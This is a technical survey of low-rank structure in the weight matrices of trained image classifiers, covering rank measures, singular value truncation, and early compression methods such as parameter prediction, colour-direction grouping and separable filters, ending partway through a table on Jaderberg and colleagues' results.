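# Low-rank structure in the trained weights of image classifiers, and the compression methods built on it

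## How an image classifier's weights form matrices, and what low rank means

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label from a fixed list, such as the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, a benchmark with 1.3 million labelled training photographs. Most modern classifiers are neural networks, which turn pixels into a score for each label through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix, a table of stored numbers called weights. The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions in its output. A low-rank matrix can be stored in little memory and multiplied by quickly.

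The weight matrices of trained classifiers often lie close to matrices of much lower rank, and engineers use this to shrink the networks. This work goes back to a 2013 finding that a small subset of a layer's weights is enough to predict the rest, which Denton, Zaremba and colleagues built on in *Exploiting Linear Structure Within Convolutional Networks for Efficient Evaluation* (2014). Researchers use "rank" for several different quantities, and some of their apparent disagreements come from measuring different ones.

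### What the layers compute

A layer takes a list of numbers h and returns σ(Wh + b), the general form given in *Low-Rank Tensor Decompositions for the Theory of Neural Networks* (Borsoi, Usevich and Clausel, 2025). W is the weight matrix, b is a list of offsets, and σ is a simple nonlinear function that acts on each entry separately. A common choice, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero. Without σ, the whole chain of layers would reduce to one matrix multiplication.

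In a fully connected layer, every output depends on every input, and each of these connections has its own weight, so a layer with n inputs and m outputs has an m × n weight matrix. These matrices can be large. The VGG networks, which Simonyan and Zisserman (2014) presented in *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition*, end in three fully connected layers with 4,096, 4,096 and 1,000 outputs. The first has 25,088 inputs and about 103 million weights. The second is a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix with 16.8 million weights. The third produces the label scores, which a fixed function, the softmax, converts to probabilities. Together, the three layers hold roughly nine tenths of the 138 million weights in the 16-layer version.

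A convolution layer gets by with far fewer, because it applies the same small set of weights all over the image. Its input is a stack of channels: red, green and blue for a raw photograph, and maps of more abstract patterns deeper in the network. Each output channel has its own filter, a small block of weights that slides across the input. At each position the layer multiplies the numbers under the filter by the filter's weights and adds up the products. Denton and colleagues write this as

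T(f, x, y) = Σ_c Σ_x′ Σ_y′ I(c, x − x′, y − y′) W(c, x′, y′, f)

where I is the input, T the output, c an input channel and f an output channel. The kernel W has four indices here, so it is not yet a matrix. But at any one position the sum is just a product of two lists, the patch of input under the filter and the filter itself. Write each filter out as a single row and stack the rows, and the result is a matrix with one row per output channel and (input channels × kernel width × kernel height) columns. Multiplying the flattened patch by this matrix gives every output channel at that position. A VGG layer with 3 × 3 filters and 512 channels in and out becomes a 512 × 4,608 matrix.

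González-Martínez and Liu (2026) use this reshaping in *SLORR*, a method for making networks easier to compress, and it is common in that line of work. Under this reshaping, a rank-k version of the matrix amounts to a convolution with only k filters, followed by a 1 × 1 convolution that mixes their outputs. For the first layer of their network, Denton and colleagues instead treated each filter as a small matrix of colours by pixel positions. Different foldings of one kernel generally have different ranks, so a reported rank for a convolution layer means little unless the author states the folding. Borsoi and colleagues also point out that one notion of rank for arrays with three or more indices can exceed the array's dimensions.

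The vision transformer, which Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) introduced in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, uses almost no convolution. It cuts the image into square patches and multiplies the pixels of each patch by a weight matrix to get a vector, the patch's token. A 224 × 224 image cut into 16 × 16 patches gives 196 tokens, which then pass through a stack of blocks. In the first half of each block, called attention, three weight matrices turn every token into a query, a key and a value. For each token, the block averages all the values, giving more weight to those whose keys better match the token's query. It then multiplies this average by a fourth matrix and adds the result to the token. In the second half, two fully connected layers process each token separately. After the last block, a final layer computes label scores from either the average of the tokens or an extra token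 included for this purpose.

A vision transformer's weights need hardly any reshaping because nearly all of them are already in matrices. In the base-size model, each of the 12 blocks has four 768 × 768 matrices, one 3,072 × 768 matrix and one 768 × 3,072 matrix. Together these hold about 85 million of the model's 86 million weights. The attention pattern, a table of how much each token draws on each other token, is also a matrix, but the network computes it anew for each image rather than storing it as weights, so results about its rank are separate from results about the rank of the weights.

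### How training sets the weights

Training starts from random weights. At each step the training program draws a small batch of labelled images, runs the network on them and computes a loss, typically minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct label. It then works out the gradient G, which records for each weight how fast the loss rises as that weight rises. Stochastic gradient descent moves every weight a little way against its gradient, and "stochastic" refers to the random choice of batch. Weight decay adds a slight shrinkage, so that the full step is

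W ← (1 − ηλ)W − ηG

where η is the learning rate and λ the strength of the decay. For plain stochastic gradient descent this is equivalent to adding a penalty on the squared size of the weights to the loss, as Andriianov, Veprikov and Beznosikov (2026) note in *Spectral Weight Decay*. The equivalence fails for optimisers such as Adam, which rescale the step for each weight separately. The variant AdamW therefore applies the shrinkage outside the rescaling.

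Simonyan and Zisserman trained on batches of 256 images for 370,000 steps, with λ = 0.0005 and an initial learning rate of 0.01. Zhong, Milsom and Murray (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Muon*, still use the same basic recipe, stochastic gradient descent with weight decay, as the baseline for ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer convolutional network. For a small vision transformer, their baseline is AdamW. Neither recipe includes a term that explicitly rewards low rank.

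### Singular values and the best approximation

Every m × n matrix has a singular value decomposition,

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + σ₃u₃v₃ᵀ + …

The v's are perpendicular unit vectors in the input space, and the u's are perpendicular unit vectors in the output space. The singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … ≥ 0 (unrelated to the nonlinear function σ above) are the stretching factors, so W maps v₁ to σ₁u₁. W turns a sphere of radius one into an ellipsoid, and the singular values are the lengths of its half-axes. The rank is the number of nonzero singular values. Truncation to rank k keeps only the first k terms of the sum.

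The Frobenius norm and the spectral norm are the usual measures of how much truncation drops. The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, or equivalently of the squared singular values. The spectral norm is the largest singular value, which is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch any input. Eckart and Young proved in 1936 that no matrix of rank k is closer to W in the Frobenius norm than W's rank-k truncation. Mirsky extended this in 1960 to every norm that depends only on the singular values, as Duan and Montúfar (2025) recount in *Understanding Learning Invariance in Deep Linear Networks*.

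The spectral-norm case has a short proof. Any matrix B of rank k has only k independent outputs, so some combination x of the k + 1 directions v₁ to vₖ₊₁, with length one, must give Bx = 0. W stretches every combination of these directions by at least σₖ₊₁. Since Bx = 0, W − B stretches x by as much as W does, so the error is at least σₖ₊₁ for every choice of B. Truncation gives an error of exactly σₖ₊₁.

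The theorem is about distance between weights, but a user of the network cares about its answers. Denton and colleagues note that the squared Frobenius norm of W is the average squared size of its output when the inputs are random and equally spread over all directions. Real inputs to a layer are not spread equally, so an error along a direction that images never excite has no effect, while a small error along one they often excite may change labels. Denton and colleagues therefore also considered weighting the error by how the layer's actual inputs vary, and under that criterion plain truncation is generally no longer the best choice.

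### Measures of rank

Exact rank is nearly useless for describing trained networks, because training rarely pushes a singular value to exactly zero. Random matrices have full rank too. *Analytic Insights into Structure and Rank of Neural Network Hessian Maps* (2021) includes a lemma that an m × n matrix of independent random numbers from a continuous distribution has rank min(m, n) with probability one. Researchers therefore need measures that discount small singular values. For example, a 6 × 6 matrix with singular values 8, 4, 2, 1, 0.5 and 0.5 has an exact rank of 6, even though the last two values are much smaller than the first.

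| Measure | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Exact rank | number of non-zero singular values | 6 |
| Stable rank | sum of squares ÷ largest square = 85.5 ÷ 64 | 1.34 |
| Effective rank | exponential of the entropy of the singular values, scaled to sum to one | 3.83 |
| Share of squared size in the top two directions | (64 + 16) ÷ 85.5 | 94% |

Dividing each singular value by their sum, 16, gives the fractions 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16, 1/32 and 1/32. Their entropy, −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, is 1.94 bits, and the effective rank is 2 raised to that power, or 3.83. If all six singular values were equal, the effective rank and the stable rank would both be 6.

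Someone could correctly describe this matrix as having rank 6, about 4 or about 1. The 94% figure makes the approximation look slightly better than it is. Truncation to rank 2 leaves a Frobenius error of √5.5 ≈ 2.35, about a quarter of the matrix's total norm of 9.25.

The stable rank never exceeds the effective rank, as *ER-LoRA* (2025), a paper on estimating depth from images, points out, but it can be far smaller. For example, a matrix with one singular value of 100 and ninety-nine of 10 has a stable rank of 1.99 and an effective rank of 88. Truncating it to rank 2 would discard almost half of its squared size, so the stable rank is a bad guide to compression here. Andriianov and colleagues chose the effective rank for this reason. In their language models, truncating each matrix to its effective rank preserved quality, and truncating further degraded it sharply. Those models came from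 one family and were trained with a penalty that favours low rank, so the result doesn't make the effective rank a general threshold.

The decay term in each training step multiplies every singular value by 1 − ηλ. All four measures stay the same when every singular value shrinks by the same factor, so weight decay cannot lower the rank on its own. If it lowers the rank in practice, it must do so by interacting with the gradient.

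Papers also differ in how they report effective rank. Zhong and colleagues add up the effective ranks of the four matrices in a transformer block (they count query, key and value as one), while Andriianov and colleagues report a weighted average over matrices. *Estimating the Effective Rank of Vision Transformers via Low-Rank Factorization* (2025) gives most matrices in the network the same rank and measures how accuracy changes with it, so its "effective rank" describes the whole network. A low figure also needs a baseline, since even a random matrix has unequal singular values.

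### When a factorised layer is smaller

A rank-k matrix saves space only if the network stores it as a product of two thin matrices, m × k and k × n. González-Martínez and Liu obtain the two factors from the truncated decomposition and give each one the square roots of the singular values. The original layer has mn weights and the factorised layer has mk + kn = k(m + n). The second number is smaller when

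k < mn/(m + n)

and this bound is the break-even rank. The count of multiplications per input obeys the same formula.

For a square matrix the break-even rank is half the full rank, so a matrix can be measurably low rank and still not worth factorising. A 4,096 × 4,096 layer needs a rank below 2,048 before factorising saves any weights. At rank 350 it has 2.87 million weights instead of 16.8 million, a 5.85-fold reduction. For elongated matrices the break-even rank is a larger fraction of the full rank. The 3,072 × 768 matrices of the base-size vision transformer break even at 614 out of 768, and the 512 × 4,608 convolution at 460 out of 512.

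Factorising a model speeds it up less than it shrinks it, because two small matrix multiplications have more overhead than one large one. Andriianov and colleagues compressed a language model by a factor of 1.89 but made it just 1.18 times faster, and their factorised models ran faster than the originals only on large batches.

### Weights, features and the change made by training

The singular values above are those of W. Two other objects in the same network can also have low rank, and papers often do not clearly distinguish the three.

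A layer's features are its outputs across many images. If these are arranged in a matrix with one row per image, the matrix's rank is the number of independent directions in which the outputs vary. A low-rank weight matrix W limits the product Wh, where h is the layer's input, to a few directions, though the nonlinearity that follows can add more. Low-rank features don't imply low-rank weights, because if a layer's inputs vary in only ten directions, Wh varies in at most ten even when W has full rank. *Adaptive Feature-based Low-Rank Compression of Large Language Models via Bayesian Optimization* (2024) describes current language models as having high-rank weights and low-rank features, and therefore compresses them through the features.

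Zhong and colleagues measure weights and features separately, on different scales. For features, they take the entropy of a covariance matrix's eigenvalues, which are proportional to squared singular values. Squaring increases the large values' share of the total, so in the worked example it would lower the effective rank from 3.83 to 2.14 with no change in the matrix.

The other object is the difference between the trained weights and their random initial values. In *Emergent Low-Rank Training Dynamics in MLPs with Smooth Activations*, Xu, Yaras and colleagues (2026) found that training a fully connected network on K classes changes each weight matrix mostly within a subspace of 2K dimensions. They proved a bound on the change outside that subspace for two-layer networks, under restrictive assumptions including a fixed second layer, and observed the same pattern in deeper networks. The pattern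 was noticeably weaker with ReLU, which has a kink at zero, than with smooth activation functions.

A weight matrix can change by a low-rank amount during training and still have full rank. In one test, on ten classes of clothing images, the matrices were 784 × 784 and started with every singular value equal to 0.1. If training changes only 20 directions and leaves the other 764 alone, the change has rank at most 20, but the trained matrix still has 764 singular values of 0.1. Its effective rank could be close to 20 or close to 784, depending on how much larger the other 20 singular values have grown.

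## Predicting most of a network's weights from a few (2013)

Denil, Shakibi and colleagues (2013), in *Predicting Parameters in Deep Learning*, wanted to make large networks more efficient to train. Engineers trained the largest networks of the time on many machines at once, and the machines had to keep exchanging updates so that their copies of the weights stayed similar. This quickly became inefficient as they added machines. Training one such network on 81 machines cut the time per batch by a factor of 12, but using 128 raised the factor only to about 14.

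If a program could compute most of the weights from a few of them, the machines would only need to exchange those few. Denil and colleagues therefore distinguish dynamic parameters, which training keeps updating, from static parameters, which a program computes once and never changes. Each machine can keep its own copy of the static parameters without synchronising them.

### Smooth filters

The idea relies on the well-known observation that the first-layer filters of networks trained on natural images tend to look like small smooth patches containing an edge or a few stripes. The weight at one pixel of such a filter is usually close to a weighted average of the weights around it, so storing every pixel's weight separately is wasteful.

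Denil and colleagues illustrated this with pictures of four filters from each of five trained models. They kept a few randomly chosen weights in each filter and filled in the rest by smooth interpolation. The results looked much like the originals.

### Fixing one factor and learning the other

They write a layer as g(vW), with the input v as a row on the left and g as the nonlinearity. W therefore has one row per input and one column per output unit, the transpose of the usual arrangement. They then factorise it:

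W = UV

U has k columns and V has k rows. U stays fixed and training adjusts only V, whereas training an ordinary factorised layer adjusts both.

V simply holds the weights at k chosen input positions, and U is a rule for filling in the others. The rule comes from kernel ridge regression, a standard method for drawing a smooth function through scattered measurements. ("Kernel" here means a measure of similarity between two positions and has nothing to do with convolution kernels.) Let α be the set of chosen positions and w_α one unit's weights at those positions. The unit's full list of weights is then

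w = k_αᵀ(K_α + λI)⁻¹w_α

K_α contains the similarity k(i, j) between each pair of chosen positions, and k_α contains the similarity between each chosen position and every position in the filter. The small constant λ keeps the curve from following the stored values too closely. Everything to the left of w_α is the matrix U, which is the same for all units.

For image patches, Denil and colleagues use the squared exponential kernel,

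k(i, j) = exp(−((i_x − j_x)² + (i_y − j_y)²) / 2σ²)

where σ is a length in pixels that controls how smooth the filter must be. Suppose that σ = 1, λ = 0 and a filter has just two stored weights, 0.4 and 0.6, two pixels apart. The similarity between the two stored positions is e⁻² ≈ 0.135, and each has a similarity of e^(−1/2) ≈ 0.607 to the pixel between them. The formula gives that pixel a weight of 0.607 / 1.135 × (0.4 + 0.6) ≈ 0.53, slightly above the average of its neighbours. A pixel four steps away from the nearer stored weight gets practically zero.

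### Counting the weights in one layer

The first layer of their main test network has 784 inputs, one for each pixel of a 28 × 28 image, and 500 outputs, for a total of 392,000 weights. Keeping a tenth of the pixels means storing 78 weights per output and predicting the other 706. Training then adjusts 39,000 weights, and U supplies the remaining 353,000.

U is a 784 × 78 matrix with 61,152 entries. With the squared exponential kernel, a program can regenerate these entries from the list of chosen pixels. If it stores them instead, the layer requires 100,152 numbers, the same as any other factorised layer of rank 78.

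As Denil and colleagues themselves point out, this layer can also be described as a pooling step followed by an ordinary fully connected layer. Multiplying v by U pools the 784 pixels into 78 smoothed readings, and V is the fully connected layer that takes those readings as inputs. One reviewer, whose comments are published on NeurIPS's *Predicting Parameters in Deep Learning* page, objected that shrinking the images, or keeping only the directions in which they vary most (principal component analysis), might bring similar gains. Both were already common practice, and the second is itself a low-rank factorisation of the first layer. The published experiments include neither comparison, so they don't show how much of the redundancy is in the weights and how much is in the images.

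### Columns, and what they do to the rank

Choosing pixels at random leaves gaps. With a tenth of the pixels stored, about 7% of the pixels away from the border have no stored pixel in the surrounding 5 × 5 square, and at σ = 1 their predicted weights are close to zero in every filter. To deal with this, Denil and colleagues split the units into groups, which they call columns (unrelated to the columns of a matrix), and give each group its own random set of pixels. Ten groups of 50 units still have 39,000 learned weights in total, but their pixel sets together cover much more of the image.

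However, with several groups, the full weight matrix W no longer has to be low rank. If a single group stores 78 pixels, W has rank at most 78. Ten groups divide W into ten blocks of size 784 × 50, each built from a different U. A block with 50 columns cannot have rank above 50, so storing 78 weights per unit doesn't limit its rank, and W can reach the full rank of 500. The ten versions of U also have 611,520 entries in total, more than the number of weights in the original layer.

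### Layers where inputs have no neighbours

The inputs to a deeper fully connected layer are hidden units, and shuffling them along with their weights doesn't change what the network computes. Their order is therefore arbitrary, and the distance between two of them has no meaning. Denil and colleagues replace distance with the covariance of two hidden units' activities over the training images, so they fill in a unit's missing weight from the stored weights of units that tend to be active at the same time. They also tried squaring the activities before taking the covariance.

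Since these covariances depend on the weights of the layers below, the network has to be trained in two stages. The researchers first trained each layer as an autoencoder, a small network that learns to reproduce its own input, and computed the covariances from the trained autoencoder. Then they trained the whole network on the labels while holding U fixed. The deeper layers of convolutional networks still have a spatial layout, so there they could use the squared exponential kernel throughout.

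### The handwritten digits

The most thorough test used MNIST, a benchmark of handwritten digits, and a fully connected network with layers of 784, 500, 500 and 10 units. Prediction applied to the first two weight matrices. The last one, with about 1% of the weights, was learned in full. Denil and colleagues compared several ways of obtaining U, each with ten groups of units per layer:

| Source of U | How the layer gets its remaining weights |
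|---|---|
| Squared exponential kernel | from stored weights at nearby pixels |
| Covariance, plain or squared | from stored weights of inputs that vary together |
| Random numbers | from fixed random mixtures of the stored weights |
| Random columns of the identity matrix | it has none: all weights except the stored ones are zero |
| Training | from a U learned along with V |

The best networks used the squared exponential kernel in the first layer and either form of covariance in the second. Their lead over the others was largest when few weights were learned. Another NeurIPS reviewer noted that the first-layer kernel might explain the whole lead, because the comparison lacked a network with that kernel in the first layer and a random U in the second. Denil and colleagues replied that they had run that network, that it did worse than the ones using covariances, and that they had left it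 out for lack of space.

The often-quoted figure of "more than 95%" comes from this network. With ten groups, they could predict that share of the weights in the first two layers, leaving about 32,000 of 642,000 to be learned. They describe the result as "without any drop in accuracy" in the abstract and "without any substantial drop" beside the plot, and present it as their best case. In a thesis on the same work, *Predicting parameters in deep learning*, Shakibi (2014) reports more cautiously that learning 10% of the weights was enough in some cases to avoid a significant loss.

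Even this best case is not clear evidence of low rank. At 5%, each unit in the first layer stores 39 weights, so ten groups allow a rank of up to 390, which is above the break-even rank of 305 for a 784 × 500 matrix. The first weight matrix could therefore have had too high a rank to be worth factorising, even though the network had few free parameters.

### Photographs and speech

The savings were smaller on photographs. The network for CIFAR-10, a benchmark of 32 × 32 colour images in ten classes, had three convolution layers (48 filters of 8 × 8, then 64 of 8 × 8 and 64 of 5 × 5), followed by a fully connected layer of 500 units and the label layer. The stored positions were the same for all input channels. A second-layer filter, for example, has 8 × 8 × 48 = 3,072 weights, so storing a quarter of the positions leaves 768 to learn.

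Denil and colleagues report that learning only 25% of the weights outside the label layer had a negligible effect on accuracy. A NeurIPS reviewer doubted this because the plot in the submitted version seemed to show accuracy falling by 5 to 6 percentage points even when the network learned half of its weights. The plot has no error bars, and the published reply did not address this objection. The claim about this network is therefore much weaker evidence than the MNIST result.

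They also tested reconstruction ICA, a single-layer method that learns filters from images without labels. The filters' outputs then go to a separate classifier. On CIFAR-10 and on STL-10, a benchmark of higher-resolution photographs, they could predict more than half of the weights without a substantial drop in accuracy. The reviewer who questioned the convolutional result wrote that, for STL-10, 40% or more of the weights had to be learned rather than predicted.

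A further test with reconstruction ICA compared two models with the same number of learned weights. One learned all the weights of its filters, while the other had twice as many filters and learned half of the weights in each. The second model was more accurate, clearly so on CIFAR-10, though the same reviewer saw little difference on STL-10. The test was small, but it is important because it was the only one that compared these two uses of the same number of weights. Showing that a network still works with fewer learned weights is a fairly weak result if an ordinary smaller network would have done just as well.

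The only experiment outside images was on speech. It used TIMIT, a collection of recorded sentences labelled by speech sound, and a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units, with covariance-based prediction in both. The work was meant to save time and communication across several machines, but none of the experiments measured those savings.

### Learning both factors did worse

When Denil and colleagues tried the most direct low-rank method, learning U and V together, the network did worse than one with an ordinary full matrix. This result is easy to miss because the study is widely known for low-rank weights.

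The failure must come from the training, or from how well the solutions it finds generalize to new images. Freeing U cannot reduce capacity, because any W that a fixed U can produce is also available when U is free.

In their reply to the NeurIPS reviewers, they attributed it to an ambiguity in the factorisation. For any invertible k × k matrix Q, the pairs (U, V) and (UQ, Q⁻¹V) give the same W, but they train differently. If G is the gradient with respect to W, then the gradients for U and V are GVᵀ and UᵀG. A small gradient step in V therefore changes W by −ηUUᵀG, where η is the learning rate. If U is made ten times larger and V ten times smaller, W stays the same, but the change from a step in V becomes a hundred times larger and the change from a step in U a hundred times smaller. One reviewer noted that starting both factors at zero would prevent training, because both gradients would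 be zero.

The paper did not test this explanation, and its MNIST comparison is flawed. The network with two learned factors skipped the autoencoder stage, which was extremely unstable for it, while every other network went through that stage first. This difference may account for some of the gap. Researchers later found ways to train factorised layers much more successfully.

This was one of the first reports of the problem, though possibly not the first. *Deep Fried Convnets* (Yang, Moczulski and colleagues, 2014), a follow-up that Denil co-wrote, cites a separate study that saved many weights by factorising the label layer but got poor results for internal layers. Yang and colleagues therefore abandoned low rank for those layers. Instead, they multiplied the input by a chain of fixed matrices and learned diagonal ones. The product of these matrices generally has full rank, even though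 it contains few learned numbers. On ImageNet, their network matched a standard convolutional network while using about half as many weights.

### Ordinary training was a separate question

Apart from the pictures of filters, all the evidence in the 2013 study comes from networks whose weights were constrained from the start. Denil and colleagues showed that good solutions exist within a restricted set of weights. They did not train ordinary networks and compute the singular values of their weight matrices, so the study does not establish whether unrestricted training ends up near that set. A network could have many good solutions both inside and outside the set.

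In *Bayesian Neural Network Priors Revisited* (2021), Fortuin, Ober and colleagues checked the smoothness assumption in ordinarily trained networks. They trained a 20-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 ten times, without weight decay, and measured how the nine weights in each 3 × 3 filter vary together. Neighbouring weights were correlated in every layer, and more strongly in the later ones. So smoothness extends beyond the first layer, where Denil and colleagues had the strongest intuition for it. Fortuin and colleagues also found some spatial correlation in the first layer of a fully connected network. They found no correlation between channels, but since the order of channels is arbitrary, their method could not have detected most forms of it.

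A 3 × 3 filter has few weights to interpolate between, though. Trockman, Willmott and Kolter (2022) make this point about the small filters that were standard for years in *Understanding the Covariance Structure of Convolutional Filters*, and study newer networks with 7 × 7 or 9 × 9 filters. They found strong, regular correlations in these larger filters, similar enough across networks that the covariances from a small network could be used to initialise a larger one. They then wrote a formula for such covariances and drew random filters from it. In some cases, networks with these filters left untrained beat networks whose filters were trained from a standard random start. This goes further than the 2013 result, although it concerns filters that each act on a single channel and hold only a small part of a network's weights.

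Attempts to build in smoothness have had mixed results. Denil and colleagues mention that Lang and Hinton tried a smoothness penalty in 1990 and found that it always hurt performance. In *Learning a smooth kernel regularizer for convolutional neural networks* (2019), Feinman and Lake used a penalty based on correlations learned from previously trained networks, and it gave better results than a plain penalty on squared weights.

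Smooth filters do not by themselves make the reshaped matrix of a convolution layer low rank. If every 3 × 3 slice in the 512 × 4,608 matrix of a VGG layer were perfectly flat, with nine equal weights, each row would contain 512 independent numbers, each repeated nine times, and the matrix could still have its full rank of 512. Low rank under this reshaping requires the filters of different output channels to resemble each other or to be mixtures of one another.

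In *Smooth Model Compression without Fine-Tuning*, Runkel, Kuete Meli and colleagues (2025) penalise differences between the filters of adjacent output channels during training, a form of smoothness that does lower the rank. If all these differences were zero, the rows of the weight matrix would be identical and its rank would be 1. A second version penalises bends in the sequence of filters, and removing every bend would still allow rank 2. In practice the penalty is mild, and they follow it with truncation. An 18-layer ResNet with 70% of its parameters removed this way reached up to 91% accuracy on CIFAR-10 without further training, compared with about 94% for the full network.

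### What the result guarantees

The 2013 study has no theorem about accuracy. Zhang (2026), in *Sharp Approximation Rates for Neural Networks with Affine Latent Parameterizations*, reads it as support for substantial redundancy in trained weights. He also notes that the predictors and the stored positions depend on the task, and that the study does not bound the error over a whole class of functions. The task dependence applies more to the covariance kernels than to the squared exponential kernel, which is computed from pixel positions alone.

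Zhang does prove a bound of this kind for a more general setting, in which a fixed map Aξ + a turns M adjustable numbers ξ into all the weights and offsets of a fully connected ReLU network, at most P in total. Someone must choose the map and the network before knowing the function to approximate. For functions of d inputs with smoothness β between 0 and 1, the worst-case error under the best such choice shrinks in proportion to

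(P · min(M, P))^(−β/d)

So even a small fixed M is enough to push the error towards zero if the network keeps growing. But the proof packs long strings of binary digits into each adjustable number, does not count the entries of A, and does not address whether gradient descent would find a suitable ξ. The rate is also of little use for images, because with 784 inputs and β = 1, doubling M while it is below P/2 lowers the worst-case rate by less than 0.1%.

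## Replacing the layers of trained networks with low-rank ones (2014 to 2016)

Denil and colleagues restricted the weights before training began. From 2014, several groups instead started with a trained network, replaced some of its layers with approximations that required less computation, and usually trained the result a little more to recover lost accuracy. They wanted classifiers that could run on phones or serve many users at low cost, and did not mind if training still required a lot of computation.

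Researchers in this period worked on networks such as AlexNet, which won the ImageNet competition in 2012, and VGG-16. These are no longer leading classifiers, and later ones distribute their weights differently, so the compression factors below are of historical interest, but the methods for approximating a layer have lasted longer.

Saving memory and saving time required changing different layers. In the ImageNet network that Denton and colleagues compressed, the fully connected layers held most of the weights but took under 4% of the running time on a CPU. The convolution layers took 92%, with 55% in the first two. Denton and colleagues therefore truncated the fully connected layers to save memory and looked for faster approximations of the first two convolution layers.

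### Truncating the fully connected layers

A fully connected layer's weights already form a matrix, so Denton and colleagues could truncate it to rank k and store the result as two thin matrices. This changes the layer's output by at most σₖ₊₁, the largest discarded singular value, times the size of its input, so the method should work well if the singular values fall quickly.

| Fully connected layer | Rank kept | Reduction in weights | Added error (percentage points) |
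|---|---|---|---|
| First | 250 | 13.4× | 0.84 |
| First | 950 | 3.5× | 0.09 |
| Second | 350 | 5.8× | 0.19 |
| Second | 650 | 3.1× | 0.06 |
| Third | 250 | 8.1× | 0.67 |
| Third | 850 | 2.4× | 0.02 |

These errors are from after fine-tuning, which took fewer than two passes through the training images.

The reductions for the third layer look like a mistake. They match what the formula gives for a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, but this layer's matrix is probably 4,096 × 1,000, because the layer produces the 1,000 label scores and ran in about a quarter of the second layer's time. The break-even rank of a 4,096 × 1,000 matrix is 804, so rank 250 would shrink it only 3.2 times, and rank 850 would make it slightly larger.

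### Colour directions in the first layer

The first convolution layer had 96 filters, each covering 7 × 7 pixels in red, green and blue. Denton and colleagues wrote each filter as a 3 × 49 matrix, with one row per colour, and kept only the component with the largest singular value. This leaves one spatial pattern multiplied by a fixed mix of red, green and blue. A filter that detects edges in brightness has exactly this form, because its pattern is the same in all three channels. The other trained filters were often close to this form, and the approximated filters looked like cleaned-up versions of the originals.

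They then sorted the 96 colour directions into a few groups of equal size and gave all filters in a group the same direction. The layer can now convert the image into these shared colours once and apply each filter to one channel instead of three. With six colours, the number of weights falls from 14,112 to 4,722.

| Shared colours | Reduction in operations | Added error, plain approximation | Added error, data-based metric | Added error after fine-tuning |
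|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.97× | 24.1 | 5.9 | 1.9 |
| 6 | 2.95× | 16.1 | 2.4 | 0.4 |
| 8 | 2.94× | 9.9 | 1.4 | 0.2 |
| 12 | 2.91× | 3.5 | 0.7 | 0 |

The data-based metric, which weights errors by how the layer's inputs vary, cut the six-colour error from 16.1 to 2.4 points without further training. This is probably because red, green and blue values in photographs mostly rise and fall together, so an error in a filter's response to overall brightness matters more than an equal error in its response to colour differences.

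The number of colours hardly affects the amount of computation, because the filters account for nearly all of it. Twelve colours were therefore a better choice than six, since they needed almost the same number of operations and added no error after fine-tuning.

This colour structure doesn't make the whole layer low rank. The usual reshaping gives a 96 × 147 weight matrix with one row per filter. Each filter keeps its own pattern of 49 pixels, so the 96 rows can all be independent even if the filters share six colours.

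### Grouping channels before factorising

The second convolution layer, with 96 input channels, 256 output channels and 5 × 5 filters, had no such simple structure. Denton and colleagues grouped similar input channels, then similar output channels. This cuts the kernel into blocks, one for each pair of an input group and an output group. One configuration had 48 input groups of two channels and two output groups of 128, giving 96 blocks. The weights within a block resemble each other, so each block should need a lower rank than the whole kernel.

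They treated each block as an array with three indices (input channel, pixel position and output channel) and tried two ways of approximating it. The first flattened the array into a matrix, truncated that, and then truncated one of the resulting factors. This left 3.9 times fewer weights and raised the error by 0.9 points. The second found the best single product of three vectors, subtracted it, and repeated the process on the remainder. This left 5.3 times fewer weights and raised the error by 0.68 points.

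To compress several layers, they started with the layer nearest the image and worked upwards. After approximating a layer, they froze it and everything below it, then fine-tuned the layers above until accuracy recovered. They compressed the first two layers this way and stayed within about one point of the original accuracy. Each of these layers ran 2 to 2.5 times faster with less than a point of added error. They did not try to compress the whole network.

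### Separable filters

Another way to reduce the computation in convolution comes from image processing. A filter is separable if its table of weights is a column multiplied by a row, which makes it a matrix of rank 1. A program can then apply the column and the row one after the other. For a filter of s × t pixels, this takes s + t multiplications at each position instead of s × t, or 42 instead of 441 for a 21 × 21 filter.

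Learned filters are rarely separable. In *Learning Separable Filters*, Rigamonti, Sironi and colleagues therefore approximated each one as a weighted sum of separable filters from a small shared set. They chose the set by minimising the squared error in reconstructing the original filters, plus a penalty on the sum of each new filter's singular values, which pushes all but one of those values to zero. For denoising photographs, 36 separable filters could replace 256 learned ones, and 64 matched the original results to two decimal places on all four test images.

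They also tried learning separable filters directly, on medical images, but the results were less accurate than when they learned unrestricted filters first and approximated them afterwards. Denil and colleagues had the same difficulty when they trained both factors of a layer together.

Jaderberg, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2014), in *Speeding up Convolutional Neural Networks with Low Rank Expansions*, applied separable filters to classifiers. A layer with C input channels, N output channels and d × d filters needs NCd² multiplications at each position. They proposed two replacements for such a layer, Scheme 1 and Scheme 2.

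Scheme 1 applies Rigamonti's idea to each input channel. The layer applies M shared separable filters to every channel, at a cost of 2d multiplications each, and obtains MC maps. Every output channel is then a weighted sum of all these maps, which takes another MCN multiplications. The total is

MC(2d + N)

and it is below NCd² as long as M < Nd²/(2d + N). When N is much larger than d, this limit is close to d², the number of pixels in a filter.

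Scheme 2 splits the layer into two ordinary convolutions. K vertical filters, each d pixels tall and one pixel wide, read all C input channels and cost KCd multiplications. Then N horizontal filters read the K resulting maps and cost NKd. The total is

Kd(C + N)

so that the layer needs NCd/(K(C + N)) times fewer multiplications. This is a factorised layer in disguise. If the kernel is folded into a matrix with one row for each input channel and vertical position, and one column for each output channel and horizontal position, its size is Cd × Nd, and Scheme 2 gives it rank K. The break-even rank is CNd/(C + N), in agreement with the count.

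The test network read characters in photographs. It classified grey patches of 24 × 24 pixels as one of 36 letters and digits, or as background, with 91.3% accuracy. Jaderberg and colleagues approximated its second and third layers, which took 91% of the running time:

| Layer | Size of folded matrix | Break-even rank | Rank used | Reduction in multiplications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second (48 channels in, 128 out, 9 × 9) | 432 × 1,152 | 314 | 31 | 10.1× |
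| Third (64 channels in, 512 out, 8 × 8) | 512 × 4,096 | 455 | 26 | 17.5× |

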